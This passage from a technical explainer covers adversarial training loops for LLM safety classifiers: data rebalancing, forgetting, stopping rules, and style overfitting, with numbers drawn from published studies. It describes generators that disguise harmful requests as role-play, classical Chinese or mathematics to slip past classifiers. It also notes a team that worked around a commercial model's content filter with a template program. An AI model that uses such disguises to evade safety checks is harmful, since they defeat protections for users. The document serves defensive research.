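records. The rate ρ is 0.5 for the label that the deployed classifier handles better, and 0.25 for the other. The rates multiply the number of hard records, not easy ones. (A caption in the paper describes them as shares of the easy records, but the totals fit only the formula.)

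For gambling, the totals imply 1,520 hard unsafe records and 560 hard safe ones. The classifier handles safe texts better, so the calculation is:

- Unsafe: 1,520 + 0.25 × 1,520 = 1,900
- Safe: 560 + 0.5 × 560 = 840

The batch shrinks from 4,000 records to 2,740. The correction is mild, since the ratio of unsafe to safe records falls only from 2.7 to 2.3.

The researchers compared these rates with using the full batch, using only hard records, and reversing the two rates. The table's record counts for each label are calculated from the published totals and the formula. The full batch is about half safe and half unsafe.

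| Threat | Records added | Unsafe | Safe | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | Full batch | 2,000 | 2,000 | 96.9% | 2.0% | 97.3 |
| Gambling | Hard only | 1,520 | 560 | 89.9% | 8.8% | 90.1 |
| Gambling | Rates reversed | 2,280 | 700 | 96.6% | 8.0% | 94.0 |
| Gambling | Chosen rates | 1,900 | 840 | 98.9% | 1.5% | 98.6 |
| Role-play | Full batch | 2,000 | 2,000 | 97.6% | 1.4% | 98.5 |
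| Role-play | Hard only | 572 | 1,102 | 89.4% | 3.1% | 89.4 |
| Role-play | Rates reversed | 715 | 1,653 | 95.3% | 1.4% | 97.3 |
| Role-play | Chosen rates | 858 | 1,377 | 97.7% | 1.7% | 98.4 |

Two of the published figures look wrong. The F1 for role-play with hard records alone is the same as the recall. The test set has 1,260 unsafe and 643 safe prompts, so the recall and false positive rate in that row give an F1 of about 93.6. Leaving out the easy records therefore lowered the role-play F1 by about 5 points, not the 9 implied by the published figure. For gambling, the reversed rates would require about 2,280 unsafe records, more than an evenly split batch of 4,000 contains, so the exact composition of that run is unclear.

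Ming and colleagues conclude that the direction of the sampling matters more than the exact rates. Reversing the rates supports this on gambling, where the false positive rate rose from 1.5% to 8.0%, but less so on role-play, where F1 fell by only 1.2 points. The results also fit a simpler explanation, that the smaller class needs enough examples. Recall on role-play rose from 89.4% with 572 unsafe records to 95.3% with 715 and 97.7% with 858, but was no higher with 2,000. The false positive rate on gambling likewise fell as the number of safe records rose from 560 to 840, but did not fall further with 2,000. A team could probably get a similar result by setting a minimum number of examples for each label.

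Rebalancing did not clearly beat training on the full batch. On gambling, the chosen rates produced about 10 errors among 756 test prompts, compared with about 19 for the full batch, and on role-play the two were practically equal. The main benefit is a smaller training set, but the reduction is modest because each round of rebalancing removes fewer than 2,000 records and the production classifier's original training data has about 200,000.

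### Training a new classifier or continuing with the old one

A classifier that trains only on new examples can lose its ability to handle old ones. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes this problem, catastrophic forgetting, as a loss of skill on earlier tasks after further training. It happens because all tasks share the same weights. When training changes a weight to fix an error on classical Chinese, nothing in the loss function prevents that change from making the classifier worse at judging English insults.

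*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) demonstrates the effect with a very small model that learned four tasks on numbers, one after another. Its accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as it learned each new one. The forgetting disappeared when the researchers added examples of the earlier tasks that the model itself had generated. They conclude that a model can learn a new task without forgetting as long as the loss also covers past data.

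The share of old data can be small. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) studied a reasoning model that was vulnerable to later training. After further training, the model lost 13.1 points more than the comparison model, but only 1.1 points more when texts from its own earlier training made up one sixteenth of each batch. The researchers tested this only in a mild form of further training, and neither study involved a safety classifier.

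Developers can include past data by training a new classifier from the base model each round. Three projects do this, with different data:

- Deng and colleagues train on the seed data and the errors from all rounds so far. They restart each time to keep training stable.
- Ming and colleagues train on the records they have kept from every round, hard and easy.
- *CHILLGuard* trains on the seed data and the current round's rewrites only. Its developers restart to prevent the classifier from overfitting through repeated training.

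Dropping earlier rewrites, as *CHILLGuard* does, keeps the dataset small, but the new classifier may again miss inputs that an earlier version had learned to catch. *CHILLGuard* runs only two rounds of generation, which limits this risk. The risk would grow in a longer loop, because the trained generator may no longer write the kinds of text that fooled the classifier at the start.

Keeping all earlier training examples seems to prevent forgetting. Ming and colleagues' classifier had an F1 of 96.7 on disguised requests in classical Chinese when it was first trained on them, and 96.2 five rounds later. Over all six rounds, F1 on six general benchmarks changed by between −0.2 and +3.0 points.

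The disadvantage is cost. With N original examples and n new ones per round, R rounds of training from the base model process

NR + nR(R + 1)/2

examples in a single pass per round. Continuing from the last version with one old example for each new one processes only 2nR. With 200,000 original examples, 2,700 new ones per round and six rounds, that is about 1.26 million examples compared with 32,400, or almost 40 times as many. For a small classifier this is affordable. Ming and colleagues report about six hours of training per round on eight high-end graphics processors for their classifier with 1.7 billion parameters.

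Qi and colleagues instead train the latest version further in each round. They start from Qwen3Guard, an existing classifier with 8 billion parameters, and train it for 20 rounds of 500 examples each. With 32 examples per update, a round takes only 16 updates. A team that builds on somebody else's classifier may have to work this way, because retraining from the base model requires the original training data.

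To limit forgetting, they train on each rewrite together with its original. If x is the original prompt, x′ the rewrite and y their shared label, the loss for the pair is

−ln p(y|x′) − λ ln p(y|x)

The first term trains the classifier to classify the rewrite correctly. The second keeps it accurate on the plain prompt, and λ sets the second term's weight.

Suppose the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.2 on the rewrite and 0.95 on the original. With λ = 1, the loss is 1.61 + 0.05 = 1.66. One possible update raises the probability on the rewrite to 0.7 but lowers it on the original to 0.3. Without the anchor, this update would cut the loss from 1.61 to 0.36. With the anchor, the loss only falls from 1.66 to 0.36 + 1.20 = 1.56. If another update gives a probability of 0.7 on the rewrite and keeps it at 0.95 on the original, the loss falls to 0.41, so training favours the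 second update.

The anchor covers only the originals in the current batch. Each round has 25 unsafe originals, on average fewer than three for each of the nine categories in the classifier's instructions, and the loss does not include rewrites from earlier rounds. Even so, the final classifier had higher recall than Qwen3Guard on all nine collections of harmful prompts the researchers tested. The short rounds and low learning rate may have helped as much as the anchor. Qi and colleagues set λ to 1 in all their experiments, so the anchor's contribution is unknown.

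Ilin and colleagues also continue training an existing classifier, using 10,000 generated examples, but do not mention replaying old data. F1 on ToxicChat then fell while AUPR rose, which suggests that the classifier's scores had shifted relative to the threshold. Developers should check for such a shift before concluding that a classifier has forgotten something.

No published experiment compares the two approaches with everything else equal. The closest is Ming and colleagues' test of AdaptiveGuard, a system that continues training a deployed classifier when it detects unusual prompts. For the four threats that AdaptiveGuard's detector noticed, they gave it the same generated batches as their own system. AdaptiveGuard reached F1 scores between 86.4 and 94.5, while their final classifier scored between 96.2 and 98.2. However, AdaptiveGuard trains only a small set of added weights, and that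 restriction, rather than the decision to continue training, may explain the gap.

### Undoing a bad round

With either approach, developers can restore the previous version if they saved a copy. But a fault discovered late is easier to fix when every version is trained from the base model. Suppose the fifth round added a few hundred mislabelled examples and nobody notices until the eighth. Developers who start from the base model each time can delete those examples and train once more. If each version instead continues from the last, the mislabelled examples have affected the weights of every version since the fifth round, so the developers have to return to the fourth version and repeat the later rounds.

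Ming and colleagues give this as a reason for restarting from the base model. Restarting also makes it easier to change the base model. They repeated their six rounds with three other base models of up to 8 billion parameters and got similar results.

A retrained classifier can also get worse on kinds of input for which the training data did not change. The first five retrained versions had F1 scores ranging from 70.8 to 78.2 on a published attack that uses symbolic logic, although none of them had trained on that kind of disguise. Small differences in the rebalancing experiment could have similar causes, since the researchers report only one run per setting.

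Developers can catch such drops before release with a fixed rule. In *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026), a paper on automatic document sorting, a retrained classifier replaces the live one only if its F1 does not fall on any class the developers have marked as critical and its score does not fall on a test set they never use for training. For a safety classifier, the critical classes could include weapons and self-harm. They should also include harmless requests, because otherwise a classifier that flags everything could pass.

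If a new version falls short, Ming and colleagues can add a second stage of training with GRPO. For each example, drawn from all the rounds so far, the classifier gives eight answers and earns a reward mainly for correct verdicts. The penalty is larger for mistakes on examples it often gets wrong, which gives hard examples extra weight without removing the easy ones. In the role-play round, this stage raised F1 from 93.5 to 98.4 on role-play and by 1.4 to 2.7 points on the four earlier threats. But F1 fell from 73.2 to 68.7 on requests disguised as mathematics, a threat the classifier had not yet trained on.

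### Why harmless text needs the same disguise

An adversarial loop can easily make a classifier flag too much. The generator often hides an unsafe request by changing its form, for instance by asking the chatbot to play a role. If role-play appears only in the unsafe training examples, the classifier can label all of those examples correctly by flagging every role-play. It would then also flag a safe example from Ming and colleagues, in which the chatbot plays a Roman fire chief ordering bathers out of a burning building.

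If Qi and colleagues disguised only the unsafe prompts, every disguised text in the batch would be unsafe. They therefore rewrite safe prompts in the same way and keep the label "safe". Each round includes 25 unsafe and 225 safe rewrites, along with the same numbers of original prompts. Because 10% of both the rewrites and the originals are unsafe, the classifier can't use the disguise to predict the label and has to use the content.

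To measure the effect, they trained one version without disguising the safe prompts and another without any safe prompts. The table shows the share of safe prompts that each version let through. PIQA contains questions about everyday physical tasks, and JBB-Benign contains harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

| Training data | PIQA | JBB-Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe and safe prompts, both disguised | 98.8% | 80.0% |
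| Safe prompts left undisguised | 81.5% | 59.0% |
| No safe prompts | 58.2% | 25.0% |

When trained without safe prompts, the classifier flagged three quarters of the harmless requests in JBB-Benign and more than 40% of the everyday questions. This is expected because a classifier can get a perfect score on purely unsafe training data by flagging everything. The drop on PIQA after training with undisguised safe prompts is harder to explain, because PIQA's questions aren't disguised either. The researchers present each question with its possible answers, and the classifier may have treated this unusual format as another disguise.

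Recall on harmful prompts rose in both reduced versions. Qi and colleagues point out that this may simply be because the classifier flagged more prompts. A team that measured only recall would have concluded that safe training data makes the classifier worse.

The complete version still flagged a fifth of the requests in JBB-Benign. Its performance there is partly due to the safe prompts used in training, which came from OR-Bench, a collection that researchers built to test for over-blocking. The training data therefore contained many harmless prompts like those in JBB-Benign. A team that disguised only everyday questions would probably see a smaller benefit on sensitive subjects.

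When Ming and colleagues train against a new disguise, they include two kinds of safe prompts that use it. Most are ordinary requests, so the classifier learns that the disguise alone is not a sign of harm. Between 20% and 30% resemble harmful requests more closely, so it also learns to allow safe disguised prompts on sensitive subjects. When the threat is a new subject instead of a new disguise, all the safe examples are about that subject. On XSTest, a benchmark for over-blocking, F1 rose from 79.7 to 82.7 over the six rounds.

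### How much harmless text to include

The proportion of safe examples also affects how readily a classifier flags text. Suppose a phrase is three times as common in unsafe prompts as in safe ones, and the classifier has nothing else to go on. If a share s of the training data is unsafe, a well-trained classifier will give a prompt with that phrase odds of being unsafe of

3 × s/(1 − s)

With equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, the odds that the prompt is unsafe are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags it. If only 10% of the examples are unsafe, the odds are 1 to 3, a probability of 25%, and the prompt passes.

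The proportion of safe examples varies widely across published work. Qi and colleagues use 90% safe examples in each round, and about two thirds of the *CHILLGuard* training set is safe. Liu and colleagues chose 55%, partly to limit over-blocking. After rebalancing, Ming and colleagues' gambling batch is only 31% safe, but it joins a much larger training set and so changes the overall proportion very little.

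If the proportion is the only problem, developers can correct it by raising the threshold instead of retraining. This does not help a classifier that relies on the disguise, because safe and unsafe role-play would get similar scores, and a threshold high enough to pass the safe role-play would also pass the unsafe role-play. Developers cannot distinguish the two problems by comparing pass rates at a single threshold, but they can adjust each version's threshold until all versions have the same recall, then compare their false positive rates.

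Some texts have no clear label at any threshold. Liu and colleagues give these texts a separate label, "borderline". When their labelling model disagreed with a text's original label, they ran the model three more times and labelled the text borderline if the three answers differed. Borderline texts make up 5.5% of the training set. With this label, the classifier doesn't have to learn an arbitrary answer, and developers can decide for each service whether to block borderline requests.

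## Deciding how many rounds to run

Every round takes computing time and human review, and a later round can leave the classifier worse than an earlier one. Published loops run for one to twenty rounds. Deng and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the generator and the classifier settle into a stable state, which would give developers a natural place to stop. Their loop does not meet those conditions, so in practice the decision depends on measurements after each round.

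### What the convergence theorem assumes

The theorem treats the loop as a game with one objective. Training the classifier lowers it, and training the generator raises it:

min (classifier) max (generator) of Σ g(x) [−ln p(y|x)] − β Σ g(x) ln[g(x)/g₀(x)]

The first sum is the classifier's average loss on the generator's texts, and the second is the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model.

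The theorem shows that the stable state, called a Nash equilibrium, exists and that, with a suitable β, repeated updates converge to it linearly. This means that every two rounds multiply the remaining distance to the equilibrium by at most some constant below 1. If the constant were 0.5, twenty rounds would cut the distance about a thousandfold.

The proof shows that a change in one model alters the other's best response by only a limited amount. The updates converge if

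4 / ( α β δ γ^(1 + 1/β) ) < 1

where α is the smallest probability that the generator gives to any text, γ is the smallest probability that the classifier gives to any label, and δ is a lower bound on the sum that normalises the generator's probabilities.

Under this condition, the theorem guarantees convergence only for a generator that barely responds to the classifier. If the generator can write N different texts, the least likely one has probability at most 1/N, so β must be above 8N. With only 1,000 possible texts, β must exceed 8,000. At that value, a generator choosing between two rewrites that the classifier labels correctly with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2 would favour the harder one by only 1.0002 to 1.

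The practical algorithm departs from the theory in other ways too:

| The proof assumes | The published loop |
|---|---|
| Each model finds its exact best response to the other | Trains the generator for one pass and the classifier for two |
| The classifier trains on everything the current generator could write | Samples eight rewrites per seed, keeps only filtered errors, and adds them to the seeds and earlier errors |
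| The classifier can set its output for each text separately | Uses one neural network, so training on one text changes the output for others |
| There are finitely many texts, and no probability falls below a fixed minimum | Imposes no such minimum |
| β is large enough for the condition above | Uses a β of 0.01 |

The paper's formulas for the classifier update and the generator both misprint "argmin" as "argmax". As printed, the classifier formula would select the classifier with the highest loss. The surrounding text describes minimising both losses, and the algorithm listing correctly has "argmin".

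### What an equilibrium would mean for other attackers

Suppose a loop did reach equilibrium, and let V be the value of the objective there. The generator cannot raise V by changing how it rewrites the seeds, and this limits what any other attacker could achieve with the same seeds. If q is the distribution of the attacker's texts, then

average loss on the attacker's texts ≤ V + β × KL(q, g₀)

If an attacker uses only a disguise that the starting model produces once in a million rewrites, the KL divergence is at least ln 1,000,000, or 13.8. With a V of 0.1 and a β of 0.01, the limit on the average loss can be as low as 0.24, which corresponds to a typical probability of 79% for the correct label. With the same V and a β of 1, the limit is at least 13.9, so the classifier could give the correct label a probability of only one in a million. V also depends on β, so this comparison is only an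 illustration. An equilibrium at a small β would offer real protection, but the theorem does not show that the loop reaches it. At the large values of β that the theorem covers, the guarantee is too weak to be useful against unusual attackers.

The limit also says nothing about subjects that no seed covers, or about texts that the starting model would never write.

An equilibrium can also be stable and wrong. In the proof, the best classifier scores each text by the fraction of its copies that came from unsafe seeds. If nine out of ten copies of the harmless offer to buy a stranger's bicycle came from unsafe seeds, this classifier would give the offer a 90% probability of being unsafe. More rounds would not correct the mistake, because the only label the game uses for a text is the one inherited from its seed.

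Two papers on training chat models prove guarantees that sound stronger. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) shows that at equilibrium the chat model's response to any prompt is safe, but notes that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach. *MAGIC* models a game in which the chat model moves after the attacker, and its theorem covers every response the model might give, not only the average. The proof in *Chasing Moving Targets* relies on the chat model always being able to refuse, which counts as safe but unhelpful. A classifier has no equivalent option, because flagging a harmless text is an error.

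### Is the game zero-sum?

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that training a chat model against an attacker should not be set up as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. An attacker rewarded whenever the chat model did badly could succeed by making it produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. The chat model would then learn little about harmful requests.

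Their solution is to swap the goals, so that the attacker does well when the chat model complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. The attacker therefore gains nothing from gibberish. A rewrite that changes the meaning of its seed always ranks below one that preserves it.

A classifier outputs only a probability, so it cannot produce gibberish, and the objective of Deng and colleagues is zero-sum apart from the KL penalty. But label drift causes a similar problem, because the generator can earn reward from a text that the classifier judged correctly. Deng and colleagues favour rewrites whose harm rating agrees with the label to counter this. The generator's goal is then no longer the exact opposite of the classifier's, so their theorem does not describe the loop they run.

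Paulus and colleagues also object to alternating updates, where developers train the attacker, then the defender, and repeat. They consider this inefficient and potentially unstable, so they update both models together. They cite an optimisation textbook for this but do not compare the two schedules directly, so their case against alternating updates is mostly theoretical. Joint training also had stability problems in their experiments. They generate text from a running average of each model's recent weights, and without that averaging the rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, rose from 8.5% to 49.5%. Training the attacker helped, since leaving it untrained raised the rate from 8.5% to 16.6%.

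One known form of instability is cycling. *Controlled-Minimax* (2026) shows this in a toy generative adversarial network, where ordinary training circles the equilibrium without ever reaching it. In a safety loop, the classifier might get better at catching harmful role-play but worse at catching harmful text in classical Chinese, and the generator would then return to classical Chinese. Keeping the errors from every round in the training data reduces this risk.

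### Classifier results by round

The table shows the published scores for two loops after each stage. In the three stages after the start, Ilin and colleagues trained their classifier on texts from a fine-tuned generator, then from a generator after one step of GRPO, and then from a generator after two steps. *CHILLGuard* used an untrained generator in round 1 and a trained one in round 2.

| Classifier and measure | Start | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
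|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilin and colleagues, ToxicChat F1 | 0.686 | 0.572 | 0.566 | 0.470 |
| Ilin and colleagues, ToxicChat AUPR | 0.737 | 0.783 | 0.776 | 0.694 |
| *CHILLGuard* 1.7 billion, ordinary DPO, F1 | 63.8 | 77.4 | 72.6 | – |
| *CHILLGuard* 1.7 billion, adaptive DPO, F1 | 63.8 | 77.4 | 82.7 | – |
| *CHILLGuard* 4 billion, adaptive DPO, F1 | 79.9 | 85.5 | 89.4 | – |
| *CHILLGuard* 8 billion, adaptive DPO, F1 | 78.9 | 84.4 | 89.8 | – |

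Ilin and colleagues conclude that the gains tend to converge after one iteration, which fits three of their test sets better than it fits ToxicChat. On ToxicChat, F1 fell at every stage, and AUPR ended below its starting point. On the other three, F1 rose after the first stage, and AUPR rose from 0.704 to 0.751 on OpenAI's moderation data and from 0.913 to 0.914 on WildGuard. The researchers give no results on these three sets for the GRPO stages, so it is unclear whether a second or third stage would have helped there.

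They also report beating the best earlier classifier on ToxicChat, which had an F1 of 0.669 and an AUPR of 0.755. Their starting classifier beat it only on F1, and the version after the first stage beat it only on AUPR. No version from the loop beat it on both, but the classifier they trained separately on filtered examples did.

### How F1 can fall while AUPR rises

Retraining can improve the ranking, which AUPR measures, and still leave the threshold in the wrong place for F1. Suppose a test set has three unsafe prompts and five safe ones, and the threshold is 0.5:

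| Prompt | Score before retraining | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe A | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Unsafe B | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Unsafe C | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| Safe D | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Safe E | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Safe F | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Safe G | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Safe H | 0.05 | 0.55 |

Before retraining, the classifier flags A, B and D. Precision and recall are both two thirds, so F1 is 0.67. Because D ranks above C, AUPR (calculated as average precision) is 0.92. After retraining, every unsafe prompt ranks above every safe one, so AUPR is 1. But all the scores have risen, so the classifier flags all eight prompts and F1 drops to 0.55. Moving the threshold to 0.85 would raise F1 to 1.

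Something similar probably happened in the first stage on ToxicChat, although the scores may have moved down instead of up. Ilin and colleagues do not report precision and recall separately, so the direction is unknown. A developer who judged the round by F1 alone would have discarded a classifier that may only have needed a new threshold. In the last stage, however, AUPR fell from 0.776 to 0.694. AUPR does not depend on the threshold, so the classifier's ranking got worse.

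### Where the gains level off

The two larger *CHILLGuard* classifiers were still improving when their developers stopped. The largest gained 5.5 points in round 1 and 5.4 in round 2. Since each round replaces the previous batch of rewrites instead of adding to it, the second gain probably does not come from more text. But the developers report scores by round only on their own test set, which was made partly by a similar rewriting process.

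The overall scores also hide losses in some categories. When the smallest classifier fell from 77.4 to 72.6 with ordinary DPO, four of the five broad harm categories lost between 1 and 4 points. The fifth, which covers the safety requirements of specific services, lost 14 points and ended 13 points below the classifier trained on seed data alone. The 4-billion-parameter classifier gained 3 points overall with ordinary DPO but lost 2.5 points on violations of people's rights and interests.

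Deng and colleagues saw most of their improvement in the first round, which raised average F1 from 63.3 to 70.8. The final classifier averages about 73 over four languages. If the earlier averages also cover all four, the later rounds added only two or three points. By the second round, performance in Spanish and German had caught up with French, and all three were closer to English. Much of the first-round gain probably came from making up for the shortage of other languages in the seed data, which was four fifths English, and later rounds can't repeat that gain.

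Qi and colleagues ran 20 rounds, but with only 500 examples each. The whole run used 10,000 examples, as many as Ilin and colleagues generated for a single stage. Advice such as "stop after two rounds" is therefore of little use unless it also gives the number of examples per round.

Their matched comparison is the best evidence that dividing the work into rounds helps. The starting classifier had an average recall of 84.7%. Training on a fixed dataset with the same budget raised it to 89.6%, and the full system raised it to 95.0%, about twice the gain. The versions with a fixed pool of strategies came in between. The researchers do not give recall after each round, and the last ten rounds may have contributed much less than the first ten.

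Experiments on other ways of protecting chat models cover more rounds. *EvoDefense* (2026) compared 1, 2, 5 and 10 rounds of a defence against several automated attacks. For most models, the second round brought the largest improvement. On one model, it cut the success rate of the attack PAIR from 8.1% to 2.8%. Beyond two to five rounds, the results levelled off or fluctuated. Another attack on the same model succeeded 4.4% of the time after one round and after two, but 6.6% of the time after five.

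*CHASE* (2026) ran three rounds and measured how harmful the chat model's answers were under five attacks it had not trained on. Compared with the original model, harmfulness was 43% lower after one round, 66% lower after two and 76% lower after three. The paper treats these shrinking gains as a sign of convergence. They are consistent with convergence, but three points could fit many other curves.

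*RvB* (2026) stopped while its guardrail was still improving. After four rounds, the guardrail blocked 45% of the newest attacks, compared with none at the start.

### Rules for stopping

A stopping rule needs a test set generated outside the loop. The set should contain both unsafe and harmless prompts, labelled by humans, and stay the same from round to round. After each round, developers can compute AUPR, then set the threshold to give a fixed false positive rate, such as 1%, and compare recall with earlier rounds. Fixing the false positive rate avoids the threshold problem that affected F1 on ToxicChat.

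A small gain in recall may be due to chance. Suppose the test set has 1,000 unsafe prompts, and the new version of the classifier catches 30 that the old one missed but misses 15 that the old one caught. Recall rises by 1.5 percentage points. If the two versions were equally good, each of the 45 changed verdicts would be equally likely to be a new catch or a new miss, and the net change would have a standard deviation of √45, or 6.7 prompts. The net gain of 15 is more than twice that, so it is probably real. With 30 new catches and 25 new misses, the net gain of 5 would be less than the standard deviation of 7.4, so it would be no evidence of progress. Training twice on the same data with different random seeds shows how much recall varies because of randomness in training.

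If the gains shrink steadily, developers can estimate how much is left. When each gain is a fraction r of the one before, all future gains add up to

last gain × r / (1 − r)

In *CHASE*, the gains were 43, 23 and 10 percentage points, so r was between about 0.4 and 0.5, and further rounds might add another 7 to 11 points in total. The same calculation for Deng and colleagues' results gives about one more point of F1. For the largest *CHILLGuard* classifier, r is close to 1, so the gains had not begun to level off and the formula gives no useful estimate. Estimates from only two or three rounds are rough, but they are good enough to compare with the cost of another round.

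The release rule from *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* is useful here too because it rejects any version that gets worse on a critical category. If the developers had marked the category that lost 14 points in *CHILLGuard* as critical, the rule would have rejected that version regardless of its average score.

The success rate of the newest generator against the newest classifier is a poor guide to when to stop, because both change at once. *FORK* (2026), which trains a guardrail for a model that carries out tasks, gives an example. When the researchers tested every saved attacker against every saved guardrail on the 65 pairs of tasks from training, the average success rate stayed between 32.7% and 37.5% after the early rounds. The later updates had made the guardrail neither better nor worse on these tasks, so the team could have stopped earlier, though performance on new tasks could differ.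 Comparing only the newest pair would have suggested that the guardrail was getting worse, because the attacker's success rate against the current guardrail rose after each update, from 35.9% to 37.5% in one round, from 31.2% to 35.9% in the next and from 37.5% to 39.1% in the last.

The same kind of grid reveals cycles. If a new classifier does worse against an old generator than its predecessor did, it has lost an earlier improvement, and bringing back old training examples will help more than another round. Qi and colleagues tested seven saved versions of each side and found the healthy pattern, in which later classifiers resisted earlier generators better. Later generators still beat earlier classifiers easily, and one got past the first saved classifier on 84% of harmful requests.

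Another sign is the number of real errors the generator finds. With the 3% label drift assumed earlier, a classifier that is 90% accurate on the rewrites yields 500 real errors from about 5,200 rewrites. At 99% accuracy, finding 500 takes about 52,000 rewrites, and three quarters of the apparent errors have wrong labels. If reviewers find that most of a sample of apparent errors is mislabelled, the developers should stop or improve the label check before continuing. The size of each new training batch can't replace this count. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) kept between 130 and 170 examples in each of its ten rounds, but these included repeats from earlier rounds and cases the guard had already handled correctly.

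Reviewers should also look at the quality of the errors, because a rising success rate alone may not justify more rounds. In *CHASE*, the attacker's success rate rose from 51% to 76% over three rounds, but the average rating for how convincing the resulting answers were fell from 4.79 to 2.38 out of 5. In a classifier loop, the equivalent would be a growing number of errors on texts that no real user would send.

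When all these measures level off, the generator may be missing errors that the classifier still makes. Before stopping, developers can have a generator built from a different starting model write one batch from the same seeds. If it finds real errors much more often, replacing the generator will help more than running another round with the old one.

A simple policy is to save every version, stop after two consecutive rounds without a clear improvement, and release the best version, which may not be the last. Ilin and colleagues would have stopped after the third stage and released the first-stage classifier if they had applied this policy to AUPR on ToxicChat. With F1 at a fixed threshold, they would have released the classifier that had never been through the loop. Picking the best of several versions on one test set also makes that version look better than it is, so the published score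 should come from a separate set that wasn't used to choose the version.

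## Keeping the classifier from overfitting to the generator's style

Retraining can raise a classifier's score on generated text without making it much better at detecting harm. Every language model uses some words, sentence lengths and levels of formality more than others. If most of the generated texts in the training data are unsafe, the classifier can label most of them correctly by recognising the generator's style. It will then do well on a test set from the same generator but may do badly on messages from people.

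### How a style comes to predict a label

Suppose the school's developers start with 10,000 human-written texts, half of them unsafe. Most of the errors the loop finds are requests for help with theft that the classifier missed, so 1,800 of the 2,000 generated texts the developers add are unsafe.

| Texts | Unsafe | Safe | Odds of "unsafe" from style alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 to 1 |
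| Generated, as the loop found them | 1,800 | 200 | 9 to 1 |
| Generated, balanced | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 to 1 |

If style and content provide independent evidence, a well-trained classifier multiplies the two:

odds of "unsafe" = odds from style × odds from content

A harmless question about bicycle locks might have content that makes it four times as likely to be safe as unsafe. If it is written in a human style, the odds of "unsafe" are 1 to 4, a 20% probability, and the classifier passes it. The generator's style raises the odds to 9 to 4, or 69%, so the classifier flags the same question. People who write formally or ask a chatbot to draft their messages would run into this error most often.

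The shortcut also makes the classifier miss harm in other styles, because it learns less from the unsafe examples. An example changes the classifier less when the classifier already gives the correct label a high probability p. Once the classifier gives every text in the generator's style a 90% probability of being unsafe, each of the 1,800 unsafe examples has a training strength, 1 − p, of only 0.1, for a total of 180. With 1,000 examples of each label, style provides no information, so p starts at about 0.5 and the unsafe examples have a total strength of 500. The unbalanced batch has 800 more unsafe texts, but their total strength is only about a third as large, so the classifier learns less about what a veiled request looks like. When a student then writes such a request in ordinary slang, the classifier can't use the style to detect it and has learned little about the content.

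The classifier can also learn the opposite shortcut. If most of the generated texts were safe, it would treat the generator's style as a sign of safety, and an attacker could get a harmful request through by having a chatbot reword it.

The developers need both safe and unsafe texts in the generator's style for each subject, not just equal totals overall. If the 1,000 unsafe generated texts are all about theft and the 1,000 safe ones are all about baseball, the generator's style still predicts "unsafe" perfectly among texts about theft.

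Adding only the classifier's errors tends to upset this balance of safe and unsafe texts, as in Ming and colleagues' gambling batch, where most of the hard examples were unsafe. Adding every rewrite, as *CHILLGuard* does, keeps the same proportion of safe to unsafe texts as in the seeds, so the classifier can't predict a text's label from whether a model wrote it.

Even then, the generator may write differently for each label because its instructions differ. *CHILLGuard* asks for unsafe rewrites that are more implicit and subtle, though they may use explicit vocabulary, and for safe rewrites with more tactful and richer wording. In preparing its seed data, it gave safe prompts everyday edits, such as a change of tense or an added detail, and gave unsafe prompts edits designed to hide their intent. A classifier could therefore learn that tactful text is safe and that any sign of concealment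 means harm. Qi and colleagues avoid linking concealment to harm by disguising safe prompts in the same way as unsafe ones.

Refusals can make the style even more uniform. The developers of *Baszta* (2026), a Polish safety classifier, asked a commercial model for prompts about self-harm, but its content filter let through only 14 of 200 requests. They instead used a program that combines a verb, a target, an action and a context from fixed lists. With five choices for each, such a program can produce 625 prompts, all built the same way. The developers also wrote every synthetic example as a command, because users who want harmful output often give commands. Unless the training data also has enough harmless commands, the classifier can learn to treat the command form as a sign of harm.

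### Evidence from safety classifiers

The clearest published case involves language rather than tone. In an early design of *HaloGuard 1.0*, the developers translated only the harmful half of their English training data. The classifier then treated non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. The developers now translate both harmful and harmless examples into all 46 languages. They describe the failure only through this example, so it is unclear how often it occurred.

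The translating models also turned slang and terse fragments into clean, formal sentences, and the classifier could have learned to associate that style with a label. The developers now have the model describe the original's tone before translating, then keep that tone in the translation.

Ilin and colleagues warn that trivial examples can fool an undertrained classifier, and that training on those examples can cause overfitting. For instance, an undertrained classifier might miss unsafe prompts that contain the word "please". The generator would then add "please" to all its prompts, and the next classifier would learn to flag polite requests as unsafe. The researchers present this as an observation and report no scores for shorter training.

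*CHILLGuard* provides more data, but the results are harder to interpret. The table compares F1 scores for its 4-billion-parameter classifier and two competitors on the project's own test set and five other collections of prompts, all in Chinese or translated into Chinese.

| Test set | *CHILLGuard*, 4 billion | Qwen3Guard-Strict, 4 billion | PolyGuard, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CHILLGuard*'s own | 89.4 | 76.3 | 73.8 |
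| PolyGuard | 85.1 | 81.0 | 86.3 |
| WildGuard | 82.4 | 74.4 | 83.5 |
| ChineseSafe | 77.2 | 47.0 | 68.1 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 59.4 | 28.3 | 27.6 |
| SafetyPrompts | 75.6 | 43.4 | 63.8 |

*CHILLGuard* leads PolyGuard by almost 16 points on its own test set but trails it slightly on the PolyGuard and WildGuard prompts. Overfitting to style could produce this pattern, because models wrote or rewrote nearly all of the project's test set:

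| Source | Training texts | Share unsafe | Test texts | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard, Chinese part | 213,315 | 16% | 0 | – |
| OpenGuardrails | 70,908 | 57% | 0 | – |
| Prompts a model wrote from social media posts | 40,920 | 57% | 18,600 | 57% |
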